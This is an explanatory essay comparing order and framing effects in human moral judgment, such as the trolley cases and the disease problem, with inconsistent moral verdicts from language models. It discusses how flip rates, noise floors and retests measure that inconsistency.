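# Order and framing effects in human moral judgment as a benchmark for AI inconsistency

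## The question and the terms it needs

Order effects and framing effects are changes in judgment caused by how a question is asked rather than by what it is about. Psychologists and philosophers have documented both in human moral judgment. More recently, researchers have found similar shifts in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which are trained to continue text and which write their answers piece by piece. People judge diverting a runaway trolley with a switch more harshly if they have first considered pushing a man in front of one. Some language models reverse their verdict on a dilemma when its options are relabeled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Whether these are the same failing matters because people are considered morally responsible despite their inconsistency, while inconsistency in a model is often treated as evidence that it does no moral reasoning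 at all.

The human finding is based on two imaginary cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path, where his weight will slow it and he will die. One person dies and five live in both cases, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2012) explains in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that many people see nothing wrong with flipping the switch, while most think it wrong to push the man. The orthodox justification, though not all philosophers accept it, is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, according to which harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The man's body is the means of rescue in Push, whereas the rescue in Switch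 would work just as well with nobody on the side track.

Order affects judgments of Switch more than judgments of Push. People who see Push first condemn the pushing and then tend to rate Switch as similarly bad, while people who see Switch first tend to accept it but still don't accept Push. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of about the same size in professional philosophers as in other people. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) used a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of the neutral point, 4, to slightly on the bad side.

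The finding about models comes from *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025). In its dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups, such as three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light or a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. The models had to answer with one word. In four openly available models released in 2023 and 2024, new labels changed between 20% and 53% of the answers, depending on the model.

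In both experiments, the verdict changes while the facts stay the same. But people who have just condemned the pushing remember doing so, and Schwitzgebel thinks the effect comes partly from a wish to be consistent, because someone who has called Push bad finds it awkward to call Switch fine. The models saw each version of a dilemma in a separate prompt, so they had no earlier verdict to be consistent with. The human shift may therefore come from a reasonable motive applied badly, but that can't explain the effect of relabelling on the models. It doesn't explain every human shift either, since people also respond to wording when they have given no earlier verdict.

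### Order, wording and irrelevance

An *order effect* is a change in judgment caused only by the sequence in which a judge meets cases, options or considerations. Push before Switch is a sequence of cases. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the sequence of options. They showed models two short descriptions of wrongdoing, asked which was worse, and asked again with the descriptions swapped. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) varied the sequence of considerations by having a simulated user ask for advice and raise one point in favour of an act and one against it, in either order.

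A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused only by a change in the wording of the same facts or question. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the standard example in 1981. In the version that Schwitzgebel and Cushman used, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. If the description instead says that 600 people die under the first programme, and likewise gives deaths for the second, more respondents prefer the second, even though the outcomes are the same. Relabelling the options is a minimal kind of framing, because labels such as "(A)" and "Case 1" don't describe anything.

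Both definitions depend on the idea of a *morally irrelevant factor*, a feature of the presentation or surroundings that gives no reason for or against the act being judged. An unpleasant smell in the room would normally qualify. Researchers define irrelevance slightly differently. Tobia et al. write of factors "irrelevant to the truth" of a moral intuition, which assumes that moral intuitions can be true or false. Schwitzgebel and Cushman avoid this assumption by counting a factor as biasing if philosophers would not, on reflection, endorse its influence.

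Neither test settles every case. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. They excluded stories about events like a death in the family, since bereavement can excuse a person from ordinary duties, but they still say they cannot guarantee irrelevance for all purposes. Similarly, if respondents take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", the two descriptions of the disease programmes no longer state the same facts, and changing one's preference could be rational. Even the order of the trolley cases may be relevant. Sam Rickless, replying to Schwitzgebel's post, suggested that meeting Push first may make it more salient that flipping the switch is also an action, which is a real feature of the case. Nobody is likely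 to offer a similar defence for the labels "(A)" and "(B)", so new labels are among the hardest to excuse of the changes researchers have tried.

An irrelevant change in how a case is presented should not change the verdict. If a judge calls an act permissible under one presentation and wrong under another, with the facts the same, then the reasons for and against the act are also the same. Those reasons can't explain the difference, so at least one of the verdicts must be mistaken. Tennant and colleagues compare this with a model that gives 4 for 3+1 and 5 for 1+3. We can tell that something has gone wrong there without inspecting the working. Researchers can therefore test for consistency even in dilemmas that have no agreed right answer.

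The argument is weaker when the judge's two options are about equally good or bad. Picking one today and the other tomorrow need not involve any false belief, just as someone may pick either of two identical tins from a shelf. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that instability in models is concentrated in borderline cases, so this exception matters when interpreting the experiments.

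Moral judgments should respond to morally relevant changes. Tennant and colleagues give the example of someone on the way to meet a friend for coffee. Ordinarily she ought to keep her promise, but if she learns on the way that her child has had a medical emergency, keeping it becomes unacceptable, and a judge who stuck to the first verdict would be wrong. Stability alone is therefore not enough, since a program that answered "yes" to every question would show no order or framing effects but would be worthless as a moral adviser. For this reason Tennant and colleagues added small talk about the weather and new facts that bear on the decision to their simulated conversations, and checked that the advice changed with the new facts but not with the small talk.

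### How a language model produces an answer

A model's *prompt* is the text it receives, including the instructions, the dilemma, the labels on the options and any earlier turns of the conversation. The model works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A *sampling* procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Wasson and colleagues point out that the training objective, predicting a probable next token, does not require a model to weigh the values at stake in a moral question. Some models may come to do so anyway. But the labels and the facts of the case are both tokens in the prompt, and either can change the probabilities.

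*Temperature* is a setting that controls how closely the sampling follows those probabilities. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. For example, if a model gives "1" a probability of 60% and "2" a probability of 40% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the probability of "1" to about 66%. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%.

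Sampling can therefore change an answer even when the prompt stays the same. At temperature 0.6, two runs of the model in this example would disagree about 45% of the time. Oh and Demberg sampled at 0.6, so sampling may explain some of the changed answers they counted. It cannot explain all of them, because with the new labels one model almost always gave an invalid answer or chose "(B)", whatever "(B)" stood for. Tennant and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the temperature to zero. Wasson and colleagues stopped the process before sampling and read off the probabilities of the two answers, which are the same each time for the same prompt. A psychologist can only estimate a person's probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly.

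It also matters whether a model answers at once or reasons first. When the instructions demand a single word, the verdict is the first thing the model produces. When a model reasons first, its later tokens depend on the text it has already written, so considerations in that text can affect the verdict. The difference only loosely resembles that between a person's snap judgment and a considered one. Wasson and colleagues tested their models without reasoning and warn that models which elaborate before answering have reached different conclusions. In the experiments of Shaw and colleagues, reasoning first reduced but did not eliminate the influence of the irrelevant stories in clear-cut cases. A result from one-word answers is therefore weak evidence by itself about a model that deliberates at length.

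### Responding to reasons

Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible only if she has *reasons-responsiveness*, which combines *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, with *reactivity*, the capacity to act on them. If the woman on her way to the café reads the message about her child and cannot see that it bears on her plans, her receptivity is at fault. If she sees that she ought to turn back but a compulsion keeps her walking, her reactivity is. A single lapse doesn't show that either capacity is missing, since a tired parent who overlooks the message can still be someone who would normally understand it and go. Order and framing effects bear mainly on receptivity, because they suggest that something other than the reasons is shaping the judgment. How many such lapses, and of what kind, are compatible with having the capacity is a question for theories of responsibility.

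### The parity argument

If inconsistency doesn't cost people their standing as responsible agents, one may ask why it should count against a machine. The parity argument turns that thought into premises:

1. Human moral judgments shift with morally irrelevant factors.
2. We still hold ordinary adults morally responsible.
3. The judgments of AI systems shift to a similar degree and in a similar way.
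4. So inconsistency alone does not disqualify an AI system from being morally responsible.

Testing Premise 1 requires experiments that vary the order, the wording or the surroundings and check whether people's moral judgments change. It also requires retests, in which the same people judge the same case twice with nothing changed, because some of the apparent effect of wording may be ordinary wavering.

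For the argument to work, premise 2 has to mean that holding adults responsible is justified. Everyday life and the law show that we do hold them responsible, but no experiment can show that the practice is justified, and philosophers disagree about what justifies it. The first two premises are also in slight tension, because premise 2 needs more defence the more easily irrelevant things sway us. *Situationists*, who argue that small features of a situation explain much of what people do, have used findings like those behind premise 1 to question the importance of stable character.

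Premise 3 makes two claims that need separate evidence. Testing the claim about degree requires the same measure for people and models, preferably with the same cases. Oh and Demberg hold that small changes to a prompt would not substantially affect people's values, but they report experiments only on models. Wasson and colleagues say that whether such effects are larger in models than in people "remains unsettled". The results for models also vary considerably with the type of change and the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that surface edits had limited impact, while retelling a dilemma from another point of view, or asking for the verdict before the explanation, shifted blame more. Tennant and colleagues found that reversing the order of the considerations changed 13% to 22% of verdicts in four leading models of early 2026, mainly when the considerations came in separate turns of the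 conversation.

The claim that AI models are inconsistent in a way similar to people depends on which changes move a verdict, whether they move it in a predictable direction, and whether the judge can notice and correct the shift. Experiments that reword or reorder questions for models provide evidence on the first two points. Evidence on the third comes from attempts to reduce the effects through expertise and reflection in people, and through training or instructions in models.

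To reach conclusion (4), the argument also needs the principle that similar inconsistency deserves similar treatment, whoever or whatever shows it. This principle is philosophical, and someone could accept all three premises and reject it. Even if (4) is true, a model may lack something else that responsibility requires, such as understanding or the capacity to act on reasons. Shaw and colleagues find shifts in models that resemble human ones but still place responsibility with the people who design, train and use the systems, which is consistent with (4).

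## How inconsistency is measured, and how much people vary on retest

We can't tell from the published figures whether people or language models are more inconsistent, because studies of people and studies of models usually measure different things. Psychologists usually give each version of a case to a separate group and report the *mean shift*, the difference between the groups in the average rating or in the share who approve. They use separate groups because someone who has just answered one version will remember it when answering the other. Researchers who test models can give both versions to the same system in separate prompts, so they usually report the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the same judge gives opposite verdicts under two presentations. Oh and Demberg's figures for relabelling are flip rates, while the one-point rise in philosophers' ratings of Switch is a mean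 shift.

### From a mean shift to a flip rate

Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act under the first wording and 45% of another group approve under the second. If the groups are large and the researchers assigned people to them at random, we can treat both as samples of one population, in which a share *p* = 0.60 would approve under the first wording and a share *q* = 0.45 under the second. The mean shift is 15 percentage points. But the experiment leaves open how many people would have answered differently, because very different populations produce the same two percentages:

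| Out of 100 people | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Approve under both wordings | 45 | 5 |
| Approve under the first only | 15 | 55 |
| Approve under the second only | 0 | 40 |
| Approve under neither | 40 | 0 |
| **Would flip** | **15** | **95** |

In general, the flip rate *F* must satisfy

|*p* − *q*| ≤ *F* ≤ min(*p* + *q*, 2 − *p* − *q*).

The share of people who flip is smallest when all flips go in the same direction, and it then equals the difference between *p* and *q*. If *p* + *q* is at most 1, the share can be as high as *p* + *q*, because it's possible that nobody approves both times. If the sum is greater than 1, at least *p* + *q* − 1 must approve both times, so at most 2 − *p* − *q* can flip.

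Flips in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a new wording turns 20 people in 100 against the act and 20 others in favor of it, the mean shift is zero even though 40% have changed their verdict. A psychologist comparing two groups would report no framing effect. With ratings, a change in the mean also doesn't show how many people changed. The one-point rise for Switch could mean that every philosopher became one point harsher, or that a quarter became four points harsher and the rest didn't change.

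A mean shift only gives a lower limit on the flip rate. If wording shifts human approval by 15 points and flips 22% of a model's verdicts, we can't conclude that the model is less consistent than people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups can't give an accurate estimate of how far framing affects people's moral judgments, or of how much it counts against the reliability of those judgments. They therefore tested four types of framing on the same people, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

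Flip rates also miss changes in the strength of a judgment, such as a move from "slightly wrong" to "very wrong." Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing mostly leaves people's verdicts unchanged, its effect on the strength of their intuitions is already a problem for philosophers who rely on them.

### The noise floor

A judge may flip its answer when it sees the same case twice, even if nothing about the case has changed. The rate of these flips is the *noise floor*. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to a case with probability *p* every time, regardless of earlier answers. The chance of "yes" followed by "no" is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of "no" followed by "yes" is the same, so the noise floor is 2*p*(1 − *p*). A judge with *p* = 0.9 seems fairly decided but has a noise floor of 18%. The maximum is 50%, at *p* = 0.5.

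If a researcher reworded the case for the judge with *p* = 0.9 and found a flip rate of 20%, this would show almost nothing, because a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.875 would produce that rate.

A flip rate close to the noise floor (the flip rate when the same wording is repeated) doesn't prove that the wording had no effect. If the probability of "yes" is *p* under one wording and *q* under the other, the flip rate is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two noise floors leaves exactly (*p* − *q*)². For example, if rewording lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the flip rate is 26%. The noise floors are 18% and 32%, which average 25%, so a ten-point shift in probability adds only one point to the flip rate. Asking the question many times in each wording and comparing the two probabilities of "yes" is much more informative.

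At temperature zero, a model's answers barely vary on retest, but a small shift in probability can reverse them. A model that gives "yes" a 51% probability will output "yes" every time, and if new wording lowers that probability to 49%, it will output "no" every time. A judge whose answers followed those probabilities would flip about half the time with or without the new wording. Flip rates at temperature zero therefore show how often a change of presentation changes the model's most probable answer, but they don't measure how much the probability shifted.

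### Effect sizes, and what one model should be compared with

Psychologists often divide a mean shift by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their average. The result, a *standardised effect size*, lets them compare studies that used different scales. If a change in wording moves people's average rating by half a point and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the effect size is 0.33. If it moves a model's average by the same amount but the model's ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, the effect size is 2, which is six times as large.

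Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychological experiments on four models of that year, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because the models' answers varied less. In preliminary tests GPT-4 gave very uniform answers at its default temperature of 1, so the researchers raised the temperature to 1.2 to see more of the range. The standard deviation, and with it the effect size, therefore depends on a setting that the experimenter chooses and that has no equivalent in people. Raw shifts, in scale points or percentage points, are safer to compare, although temperature can affect those too.

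Almeida and colleagues treat the spread of one model's answers as analogous to the spread of answers in a human population. We could instead treat the model as one person who is asked the same question repeatedly, which can reverse the conclusion. In a population where 60% approve of an act, 40% disapprove, and everyone gives the same answer on every retest, each person's noise floor is zero. A model that says "yes" with probability 0.6 would match that population's spread of answers, but two of its answers to the same question would differ 48% of the time, making it far less consistent than any person in the population.

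Wasson and colleagues tested whether five models' choices between pairs of wrongs fitted a ranking from worst to least bad. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices if the model had to follow it at least half the time on each pair, but only 8 sets if the model had to follow it at least 90% of the time. A mixture of rankings, which treats each answer as if it came from a different member of a population whose members all have coherent views, fitted 13 sets. Neither one person with settled views nor a population of people with coherent views describes most of these answers well.

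When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices across sets and presentation orders, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking of moral values. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking did not match the model's choices in any single set, so the averages alone would wrongly suggest that these three models had a stable moral outlook.

The parity argument should compare a model with one person, since we hold individuals responsible rather than distributions of opinion. A thousand runs of one model then count as a thousand answers from a single participant. They make the estimate for that model more precise but help little in estimating how much models in general vary.

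### What retests of people have found

Retests give an estimate of how much people's moral judgments vary when the questions stay the same. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) had 122 adults judge sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must sacrifice one thing of value to save another, in two sessions at least eight days apart. Participants answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether each of five acts was morally appropriate. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which the researchers considered highly consistent. But a correlation between averages can hide many reversed verdicts. Someone who approves of only the first two acts in one session and only the last two in the next has reversed four of five verdicts, yet has the same average both times.

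In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 participants, nearly all from the UK, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five or so others. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). Six to eight days later, they rated the same acts in the same order, with only the characters' names changed. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was again 0.66. The second rating differed from the first in 49% of cases, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, and in another 11% it moved onto or off it.

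Reversal rates varied across people and cases. Without that variation, the overall rate of 14% would mean that people give their usual answer about 92% of the time. About 46% of participants reversed none of their six judgments, a third reversed one, and about a fifth reversed two or more. The rate was highest, at 20%, for a case in which an agent can push a switch to divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. It was 10% for Push and 8% for a case in which a surgeon could kill a patient to give his organs to five others. The gas case closely resembles Switch, which is also more open to order effects than Push is, so irrelevant factors may most influence the judgments that people already hold least steadily.

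Two studies of kidney allocation measured consistency by repeating the same choices over several sessions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of these pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, with 52 participants, people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial pairs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

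These percentages measure how often people gave their usual answer, which makes them look steadier than flip rates would. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time disagrees with herself on about 24% of repeats (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The group average in the study by Boerstler and colleagues is a little lower, roughly a fifth for the controversial pairs, because some participants were much steadier than others. The baseline human flip rate therefore seems to be close to zero for clear cases and around 20% for hard ones. Tennant and colleagues found flip rates of 13% to 22%, which are about as large, but those were measured at temperature zero, so ordinary random variation can't account for them.

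Close calls explain the human variation better than careless clicking, which explains little of it. In the larger experiment, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm every choice, and for the repeated pairs people went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The researchers also used each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to years of life gained, time on the waiting list and the other features, and calculated how far apart the two patients were by her own standards. On the controversial pairs, people answered less consistently when the patients were closer by this measure. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, typically 8 seconds instead of 6.

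Both kidney studies swapped the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the list of features between repeats, so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair. A few of the changed answers may therefore be order effects. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept the order fixed, so their figures are closer to a baseline of pure noise.

### Memory and honest changes of mind

Retests can overstate or understate how consistent people are. Participants who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes them look steadier than they are. New names and shuffled layouts reduce this problem, but researchers can't be sure they remove it. Someone who thinks about a dilemma in the week between tests and changes her mind for a good reason counts as unstable, although we would want a responsible judge to do this.

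Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried to find out how many of the changes were based on reasons by bringing back 241 of their participants for a third session. A change based on reasons should generally last. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it by the third as people who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist, but the odds don't quite support that. Only 12% of all judgments reversed between the second and third sessions, so even at five times the odds, roughly a third of the earlier reversals would have been undone. However, a judgment that stays the same isn't necessarily based on reasons, since a person who answered at random would also stay on the same side half the time.

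Their other tests are also only suggestive. People who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their ratings. About 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their minds, and these people accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misjudge why they changed an answer, and the study did not test whether participants responded to new arguments.

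The kidney data are just as hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers will need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

Asking people about more than one version can also change the judgments being measured. *Moral preference reversals* gives an example from six studies with 719 participants in total. People judged directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few when they rated the acts separately, but they judged the indirect killing as worse when they considered the two together. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, repeatedly asked 179 people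 about a version of Push while the number of lives saved rose and then fell. Most gave consistent answers, but about a quarter either switched at some threshold, which may be reasonable, or gave answers that depended on the numbers they had already seen.

None of this affects a model that receives each prompt separately, so variation in its answers to the same prompt comes almost entirely from sampling. Human retest results depend on memory and reflection as well as wavering, and nobody has yet cleanly separated the three.

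## Experiments on order and wording with human participants

Retests measure how much people's verdicts vary when the case is unchanged. Experiments on order and wording test whether a change of presentation shifts verdicts in a particular direction. Random variation mostly cancels out across a large group, so if randomly assigned groups see different presentations and their verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the presentation probably caused the difference.

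### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman published the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). In the original version, the disease threatens 600 people, and the risky programme has a 1/3 chance of saving them all. Of the 152 people who read the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the programme that saves 200 for certain. Of the 155 others who read the outcomes as deaths, 22% chose it. Since the shares differed by 50 points, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently under the other wording.

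Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, *prospect theory*, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses. People who read "saved" are likely to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while those who read "die" are likely to start from 600 people alive and count deaths as losses.

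Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that choosing what should happen to other people's lives is a moral judgment, although psychologists usually treat this framing effect as a finding about gains and losses. The judgment is unusual because someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths has no reason to prefer either programme, and people are least steady in close calls like this. Indifference can't be the whole explanation, because indifferent people would split in the same way under both wordings.

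Most framing effects are far smaller than the textbook example from 1981. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with almost 50,000 participants, that described the same moral options in positive or negative terms. When separate groups saw the two wordings, the average standardised effect size was 0.50. This estimate fell to 0.22 when they corrected for journals being more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. If half of all people approve of an act under one wording, and strength of approval follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 would raise approval to about 69% under the other wording, and an effect of 0.22 would raise it to about 59%. Converted in the same way, the 1981 result is an effect of about 1.4.

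Some wording effects reverse or disappear between studies. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) found that people were more willing to call flipping the switch permissible when they imagined someone else doing it than when they imagined doing it themselves. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, describes a follow-up in which Tobia and colleagues gave two dilemmas to professional philosophers, whose approval was 25 and 27 points higher when they imagined acting themselves. In a similar dilemma about a hostage called Nancy, thousands of non-academic respondents gave the same average rating whether the text used "Nancy" or "you".

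### Trolley cases in two orders

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of Wording and Framing Effects on Moral Intuitions*, tested how wording and order affect judgments of trolley cases. People agreed more with an act when the question mentioned the five who would be saved than when it mentioned the one who would die. To test order, Petrinovich and O'Neill gave sets of dilemmas in one order to some participants and in reverse to others, and asked for ratings from −5 (strongly disagree with the act) to +5 (strongly agree).

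One set of dilemmas began with Switch, followed by a case in which scanning a healthy person's brain would save five dying people but kill him, and a case in which a surgeon could cut up a healthy person to give his organs to five patients. Agreement with diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the other two cases hardly changed. Petrinovich and O'Neill did not report this as an order effect, because they tested all three dilemmas together and the result was not significant. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the figures for each dilemma and found a significant drop for Switch. In a second set, made up entirely of trolley cases, order again affected Switch but not Push.

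Lanteri and colleagues (2008) found the same asymmetry in yes-or-no verdicts. When participants saw Switch first, 94% accepted flipping the switch, compared with 78% when they saw it after Push. Acceptance of pushing the man was 46% and 48% in the same two orders.

Wiegmann and colleagues tested the pattern in a new experiment with 50 participants at the University of Göttingen, since a pattern found by going back over old data may be a coincidence. They thought order would matter more if each case closely resembled the one before it. Push and Switch differ in several ways, including physical contact and whether the victim's death is the means of rescue, so the researchers placed three intermediate cases, Trap, Redirect and Run Over, between them to introduce the differences gradually. In every case, a railway employee could save three workers by doing something that would kill one stranger.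 Participants rated whether he should do it from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"), with half starting from Push and half from Switch. Another 100 students had each rated a single case as a baseline.

| Case | Average rating when judged alone | Average, starting from Switch | Average, starting from Push | Disagreed, starting from Switch | Disagreed, starting from Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
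| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 76% | 80% |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 | 52% | 80% |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 | 40% | 72% |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 | 32% | 72% |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 | 32% | 68% |

People who started from Switch gave much the same ratings as people who had judged each case alone. People who started from Push gave lower ratings to every later case, and about two thirds of them rejected an act that about two thirds of the other group accepted. The individual answers show that disapproval tended to persist more than approval did. Of the 20 people who rejected pushing at the outset, only three approved of any later act. Of the 17 who began by approving of the switch, 11 had changed to disapproval by the time they had judged Push.

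With only 25 people in each order, the 36-point gap for Switch has a margin of error of about 26 points either way. Among those who began with Switch, 32% disagreed with flipping it, compared with 15% of the students who judged it alone. Neither group had seen another case first, so this difference also suggests that chance matters a lot. The evidence for the asymmetry itself is stronger. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) repeated the simple comparison with 162 people recruited online. Switch was rated less acceptable after Push, with an effect size of 0.60, while order had no detectable effect on ratings of Push.

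Order also affects judgments of Loop, a case the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced and used to challenge the Doctrine of the Double Effect. In Loop, the side track curves back to the main track, so the trolley would still reach the five people if the one person's body did not stop it. That person's death is a means of saving the five, as in Push, but the bystander only has to turn a switch. Many philosophers find turning it permissible. *Putting the Trolley in Order* (Liao et al., 2012) found that people judged Loop more favourably after Switch than after Push.

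Thomson presented Loop alongside Switch. In the discussion below *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, the philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested that this pairing may partly explain the profession's view of looping cases. He once showed undergraduates a case like Push and then a looping case before they had heard of Switch, and most of those who voted thought it impermissible to kill the one person in both cases. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a show of hands in one lecture. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and had seen no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they defended.

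### From cases to principles

In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the order of moral cases affects the judgments of professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people without advanced degrees. Order should have little effect on philosophers if they judge cases by applying principles they already hold. The experiment used trolley-type cases and pairs that contrast action with omission, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer him one's own. Other pairs concerned *moral luck*, the influence of chance outcomes on blame. In one, a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl.

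The main measure was whether people gave both cases in a pair the same rating. Among philosophers, 54% rated Switch and Push the same when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for non-academics. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the difference between the two orders was 25 percentage points. For action and omission, the order effects did not all go in the same direction.

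At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether using a death as a means of saving several people was morally better than, worse than or the same as causing one as a side effect. "Worse" counted as endorsing the Doctrine of the Double Effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. Endorsement was 70% among philosophers who saw both this pair and a moral luck pair in the order that favoured treating paired cases differently, and 28% among those who saw both pairs in the opposite order. For doctorate holders with a background in ethics, the last two figures were 62% and 29%.

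Cushman and Greene (2011), in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, take these results as support for the view that people, including philosophers, react to particular cases first and then construct moral principles that fit their reactions. They allow that people may reject a principle that fits. For instance, physical force makes harm seem worse, but people who notice its influence often reject it as irrelevant. One participant wrote of having been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, a view the participant later found hard to justify.

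Schwitzgebel and Cushman call their evidence for an order effect on principles tentative. Among philosophers, order affected endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect and of a principle about moral luck, but not of a principle about action and omission. Among non-philosophers, the pattern was reversed. The researchers had not predicted that the order of the moral luck cases would affect endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect, and the drop from 70% to 28% depends partly on that effect. The 16-point gap is safer to rely on because they predicted it.

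Another objection, from Rini, is that the philosophers whose answers shifted may never have formed a settled opinion, or may have had an unstable one. Professional philosophers have met the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect many times, so one would expect them to report opinions they formed years ago, which the order of cases in a questionnaire can't change. If those who shifted had no stable opinion, the experiment provides little evidence about philosophers who do have settled views and build theories on them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants in their 2015 experiment about familiarity and stability for this reason. The objection doesn't apply to non-philosophers, whose ratings shifted by a similar amount.

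### Why Switch moves and Push doesn't

One explanation, which draws on Joshua Greene's work, is that imagining pushing a man to his death causes an immediate emotional aversion. The feeling lingers, so when Switch comes next, flipping the switch seems worse than it otherwise would. Someone who starts with Switch calmly weighs five lives against one, but she feels the aversion as soon as she reads Push, and her earlier calculation does not weaken it. If this explanation is right, Push should make people judge whatever comes immediately after it more harshly, and order effects should weaken or vanish when the cases arouse little feeling.

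Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) instead proposed that the first case directs attention to part of the causal structure of the second, and Mihailov and colleagues set out how this would work. Push has a single causal chain, in which the push kills the man and his death stops the trolley and saves the five. Switch has two branches, because turning the trolley saves the five and, separately, kills the one. People who begin with Switch normally attend to the branch from the act to the rescue. They can't carry that focus over to Push, where the only route to the rescue runs through the death. People who begin with Push attend to the link between the act and the death. Switch has a matching branch, so the death on the side track becomes more prominent and the act seems worse. This theory predicts the asymmetry without appealing to emotion. It also predicts no transfer between two single-chain cases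 that don't match.

Wiegmann and Waldmann tested that prediction with a benign version of Push, in which someone shoves the five people off the track to safety and the trolley then kills another person further along. Push did not affect judgments of this case. Lingering aversion should have affected them, so the result favours the causal theory, though it comes from a single pair of cases.

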